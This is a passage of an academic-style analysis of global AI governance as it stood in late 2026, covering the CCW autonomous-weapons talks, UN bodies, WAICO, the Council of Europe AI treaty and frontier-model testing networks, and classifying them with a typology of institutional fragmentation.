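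The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 its parties told the experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In November 2024 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 161 to 3 for two days of talks in New York, open to all member states. The resolution described the talks as support for the CCW process. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argued in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that a few heavily armed states had already narrowed the text, and called for a forum "accessible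 to all and blockable by none".

The committee nevertheless kept sending the matter back to the CCW. In 2025 it called on the CCW to complete its draft with a view to future negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the CCW to move to negotiations. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

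The CCW's review conference met in Geneva three weeks later. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but its members made repeated concessions during the last night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how "protocol" became "instrument", "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

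The 128 parties agreed to draw up an instrument over the next two years, and the experts will report in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The conference president told reporters that states had launched work on an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold concluded that states that want legal protection will now have to seek it elsewhere.

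By late 2026, treaty supporters had used a second forum to put pressure on the first, but they had not moved the negotiations out of it, as their predecessors did with landmines. The General Assembly let every country take part and showed how isolated the opponents were. The pressure may have helped to secure a two-year timetable instead of five years of talks on guidelines, but it did not produce a mandate for a binding treaty. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join.

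The monitoring scheme would have detected only part of this problem. Conflict between the two forums was low and coordination was good, since the General Assembly repeatedly endorsed the CCW's work. Asking the catalyst question would have revealed the gap in the rules. To explain why the gap persisted, an analyst would also need to know which states opposed binding rules, and that the CCW's procedure let any one of them block a decision.

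### Later arguments for and against centralising

Bayer (2025) calls for an International AI Governance Organisation to prevent catastrophic outcomes, especially from artificial general intelligence or autonomous systems. Bayer considers this urgent because international relations are increasingly fragmented and no central authority can coordinate a response. But mistrust between states also makes such an authority harder to create, and Cihon and colleagues feared most that an institution would be founded in haste.

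Brookings' *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* argues the opposite. It calls consolidation premature and ill-suited to the complex and novel challenges of advanced AI, and considers the existing decentralised efforts beneficial. The two positions are partly compatible, because Bayer's main concern is catastrophic risk and Brookings' is AI governance as a whole. Governments could create a central body for the most dangerous systems and leave other subjects to many institutions, but they would still have to agree on what the central body covers.

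Some arguments for accepting fragmentation address a different problem, which is how companies can adapt to different national laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules in the European Union, China, American states and dozens of other countries will shape AI's future. Companies may adapt well while governments still lack a way to deal with risks that cross borders.

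Floridi poses a more serious challenge to the wait-and-monitor approach in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, arguing that AI governance has too many declarations without enforcement and that each new one carries less weight. Informed observers learn to expect no consequences, while the public assumes that somebody is in charge. The declarations can then do harm by absorbing campaigners' effort and reducing the pressure for binding rules.

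Floridi does not reject all non-binding rules. Some prepare the way for law, as earlier data protection frameworks did for the European Union's privacy regulation, and others replace it. Floridi suggests four signs that a text belongs to the first group:

- It has a review mechanism or an expiry date.
- It is explicitly a step towards a binding instrument, with a timeline.
- It gives specific duties to identifiable actors.
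- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

These signs would improve the catalyst part of the monitoring scheme, under which a new declaration might otherwise count as filling a gap. The CCW's November decision is doubtful by this test because it sets a date for a report but includes no commitment to a binding result.

Floridi also favours consolidation, because a unified system with credible consequences would be harder to circumvent and leave less room for forum shopping. The evidence for the loss of credibility is largely indirect, drawn from research on repeated public warnings and from the failure of self-regulation in the digital industry. Floridi concedes that the argument would fail if successive declarations turned out to make binding agreements more likely. Consolidation would also be hard to achieve, because by Floridi's own account the actors best placed to bring it about have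 the least incentive to do so. Nuclear governance did eventually consolidate, but it took decades and the pressure of proliferation crises.

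## Applying the typology to AI governance in 2026

"AI governance" is too broad to classify as one issue area, since it ranges from welfare decisions to missile guidance. Two narrower areas are easier to classify. The first is general rules for civilian AI, which concern how governments and companies may use the technology, who gets access to it, and what rights people have when it affects them. The second is the safety of the most advanced models, which concerns testing, incident reporting and safeguards for the few systems that could do the most damage. Some institutions work on both areas, and neither area includes military AI.

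The closest thing to a published classification is Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Maas calls the architecture "emerging but fragmented" in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*. Rayón-Viña (2026) writes in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that interactions between the many regimes that touch on AI can produce gaps, conflicts, loose cooperation or synergies. This list resembles the three types from 2009, with gaps added, but it describes possible outcomes and does not rate the architecture as a whole. The ratings below apply the 2009 criteria to the institutions as they stood at the start of December 2026.

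### The institutions

The UN has the widest membership. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society exchange views. Neither can make binding rules. The Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint the panel's members for three years from February 2026 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 2026). Its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

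Two other texts set out principles that are not legally binding. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed them the same year. The OECD revised them in 2024. UNESCO, which has near-universal membership, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU and 20 countries as signatories, including the United States but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) says the signatories include all G7 members, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least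 three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By October only the EU had ratified it, in May, after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

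WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but it is also meant to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", according to an article-by-article analysis of its agreement by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). The agreement covers only civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. WAICO's other functions include building capacity, matching supply and demand for AI among members, and coordinating their strategies, rules and technical standards.

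The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so WAICO could open with very few members. Its council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China has no formal veto. The quorum is also two-thirds. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision.

The institutions that deal with the most advanced models are smaller. A network of government institutes works on how to test these models. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made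 Britain its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a voluntary framework for companies to report how they manage risks. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the process. A series of international AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States, China and the EU all endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced models. Summit declarations are voluntary, however, and the United States declined to sign the one from Paris in 2025.

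### What the major powers want

The United States told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. A June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

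Abroad, the United States has focused on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by late June, when the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica is not mainly about rules for AI, so it is marginal to both issue areas, but it is good evidence of where American diplomacy is going.

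China asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). This message appeals to other governments. The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

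According to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU called the Geneva meeting a "unique moment" and argued there for an independent scientific baseline and against a race to the bottom. It is the only one of the three to have ratified the Council of Europe treaty. But it has also postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and joined Pax Silica in June.

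### The ratings

| Criterion | General rules for civilian AI | Safety of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional integration | Loose. Every country can join the UN Dialogue, but it has no authority over other bodies. WAICO's agreement promises convergence with the UN process. The Council of Europe treaty has its own membership and obligations. | Loose, with few institutions. The testing network has ten members. The G7 process draws on OECD work. Neither has authority over the other. |
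| Norm conflicts | Few direct contradictions. The principles overlap, while obligations range from binding EU law to voluntary commitments. | Few international norms that could conflict. The EU regulates by law, and the United States relies on voluntary access. |
| Actor constellations | Divided. The United States opposes the UN panel and leads Pax Silica. China leads WAICO. The EU backs the UN process and the Council of Europe treaty. | Partly divided. The United States and the EU belong to the testing network, and China does not. |
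| Closest type | Cooperative, with a strong conflictive element | Cooperative, with low confidence |

Neither area is close to the synergistic type. Advanced-model governance has no candidate for a core institution. The best candidate in civilian AI is the UN Dialogue, but it has no detailed principles for regulating the arrangements around it, and its future after May 2027 is undecided.

### Do the shared principles hide a conflict?

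WAICO's stated purposes include a "human-centric approach" and AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. One of the UN Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the OECD's principles use similar terms. In the forest study, agreement on such general principles turned into conflict once goals and instruments became concrete.

The Council of Europe treaty shows how easily AI principles diverge in the details. It requires parties to address the risks from private companies but lets them choose how. The EU declared that it would do this through the AI Act for companies in its market. Norway will apply the treaty's own principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". If the United States ever ratified, it could presumably choose much lighter measures than the AI Act, provided that they fitted the treaty's purpose.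 Companies would then face very different duties under the same treaty.

But duties can differ without conflicting. So far, an actor that follows one institution's core principles can usually follow the others' too. A developer can give the American government early access to a model and also comply with the AI Act. WAICO's published purposes would not stop a member from joining the Council of Europe treaty.

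The common vocabulary hides a disagreement, mainly over how much binding law AI needs, but there is little sign yet that one institution's rules contradict another's. WAICO has not had time to write any rules. The norms row is therefore the least certain in the table and the most likely to change.

The one open contradiction is between the UN process, which is based on the assumption that the UN may deal with AI governance, and the United States, which says that AI governance is beyond the UN's competence. Because this is a conflict between a government and an institution rather than between two institutions, it counts as evidence about actors.

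### Cooperative or conflictive?

The case for calling civilian AI governance cooperative resembles the case for climate governance in 2009, when the United States was not a party to the Kyoto Protocol but was a party to the UN climate convention. The United States voted against the AI panel but took part in the Dialogue. It has also signed the Council of Europe treaty, though under the previous administration. China takes part in the UN process and has accepted principles that came from the OECD through the G20.

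Some smaller countries also belong to institutions on both sides. Kazakhstan is a member of WAICO and Pax Silica, and Kenya of WAICO and the testing network, so governments can evidently still take what each side offers.

AI governance differs from the Kyoto case at its core, however, because it has no parent treaty like the climate convention and the United States objects to the UN bodies themselves. Sending an official to speak in Geneva is much weaker cooperation than belonging to a convention. The United States has also started Pax Silica and China has started WAICO, and neither has joined the other's initiative. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that the two initiatives together would deepen a bipolar framing of AI governance.

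If actors were the only criterion, "conflictive" would be the better label. But that label also requires unrelated institutions and conflicting core norms, and the evidence for both is weak. "Cooperative" therefore fits better, though partly because its definition is so broad. Read strictly, that definition would cover civilian AI only if the Dialogue counts as a core institution and the United States as an outsider to it, and both points are debatable.

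Some of the same participants saw WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Magliveras thinks it could matter more, because the UN is not negotiating a treaty on AI and would find it hard to ignore an organisation that did produce binding norms. The sceptics have the better evidence for now, since WAICO has only one known ratification and has not yet governed anything. If WAICO's rules did feed into the UN process, they would increase integration rather than fragmentation.

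The label for civilian AI should change to conflictive if WAICO adopts technical standards or rules that are incompatible with its members' obligations under the AI Act or the Council of Europe treaty. It should also change if the United States makes partners choose sides, for instance by closing Pax Silica to WAICO members, and China responds in kind. Kazakhstan would be the country to watch. More declarations, or more signatures on existing ones, should not change the label. A move towards the synergistic type would require a permanent UN forum with specific principles and American support. Participants in that dialogue did not expect the General Assembly to produce much without cooperation between the United States and China.

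China is the outsider on the safety of advanced models, and the evidence of cooperation here is even weaker. Participants noted that Chinese AI law uses the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led from outside China. This suggests compatible thinking, but it doesn't show that China works with the institutes that test for these risks.

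In July a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their capacity to evaluate models. The launch took place at a summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so the initiative may yet complement the testing network. If the initiative and the network developed incompatible tests, and governments began to require one or the other, the area would move towards the conflictive type. The case for calling it cooperative would be stronger if China joined the network or if the two recognised each other's results.

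The bigger difficulty is that this second area contains so little to classify. The testing network works on measurement and sets no limits on what developers may build or release. Under the G7 framework, companies report voluntarily. When institutions have hardly any binding norms, the absence of norm conflict is no achievement, and a label such as "cooperative" can make the area seem better governed than it is. The catalyst question in Cihon and colleagues' monitoring scheme, whether institutions are filling the gaps, is more informative here than any of the three types.

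### What the typology adds to "regime complex"

Around 2021, AI governance seemed to be centring on the OECD. The G20 had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and the OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members had launched in June 2020. The OECD has kept some of that influence, and participants in the 2026 dialogue discussed efforts to spread its system for classifying AI incidents. But the Council of Europe produced the binding treaty, and the UN and China created the largest new bodies.

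Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described AI governance as a "strongly decentralized" regime complex of partially overlapping arrangements with no clear central institution. They cited a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives from 2015 to 2021 and national authorities launched 154.

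In *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) likewise sees nascent and partially overlapping arrangements, and compares them with those for other transnational issues. Geith's earlier paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, maps AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

These descriptions still hold at the end of 2026, but they would hold equally well if the United States had championed the UN panel and China had joined the testing network. The typology's criteria of norms and actors distinguish that scenario from the actual one. They also capture the biggest change since 2023, which is that the two leading powers now each promote an initiative without the other. Geith's dimensions, however, capture things that the typology leaves vague, such as how many institutions there are and how densely they overlap. They would show how sparse the second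 issue area is, which the three labels do not show.

Both approaches describe institutions better than they describe power over the technology. According to the UN panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A few companies control much of this computing power. At Évian, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch. The AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the International Telecommunication Union launched in July, has about 44 members, including company executives and heads of state.

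An analyst can count such a commission as part of the architecture, because the 2009 definition covers private institutions. Companies can also count as actors, but the criterion for actors was written with countries in mind. It includes no way to weigh the importance of a firm that could make a rule ineffective by withholding a model or releasing it freely.

Domestic decisions with effects abroad are harder still to fit into the typology. In the summer of 2026 the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. That decision may have mattered more to them than anything agreed in Geneva. Similarly, the AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, although countries outside the EU have no vote on its contents.
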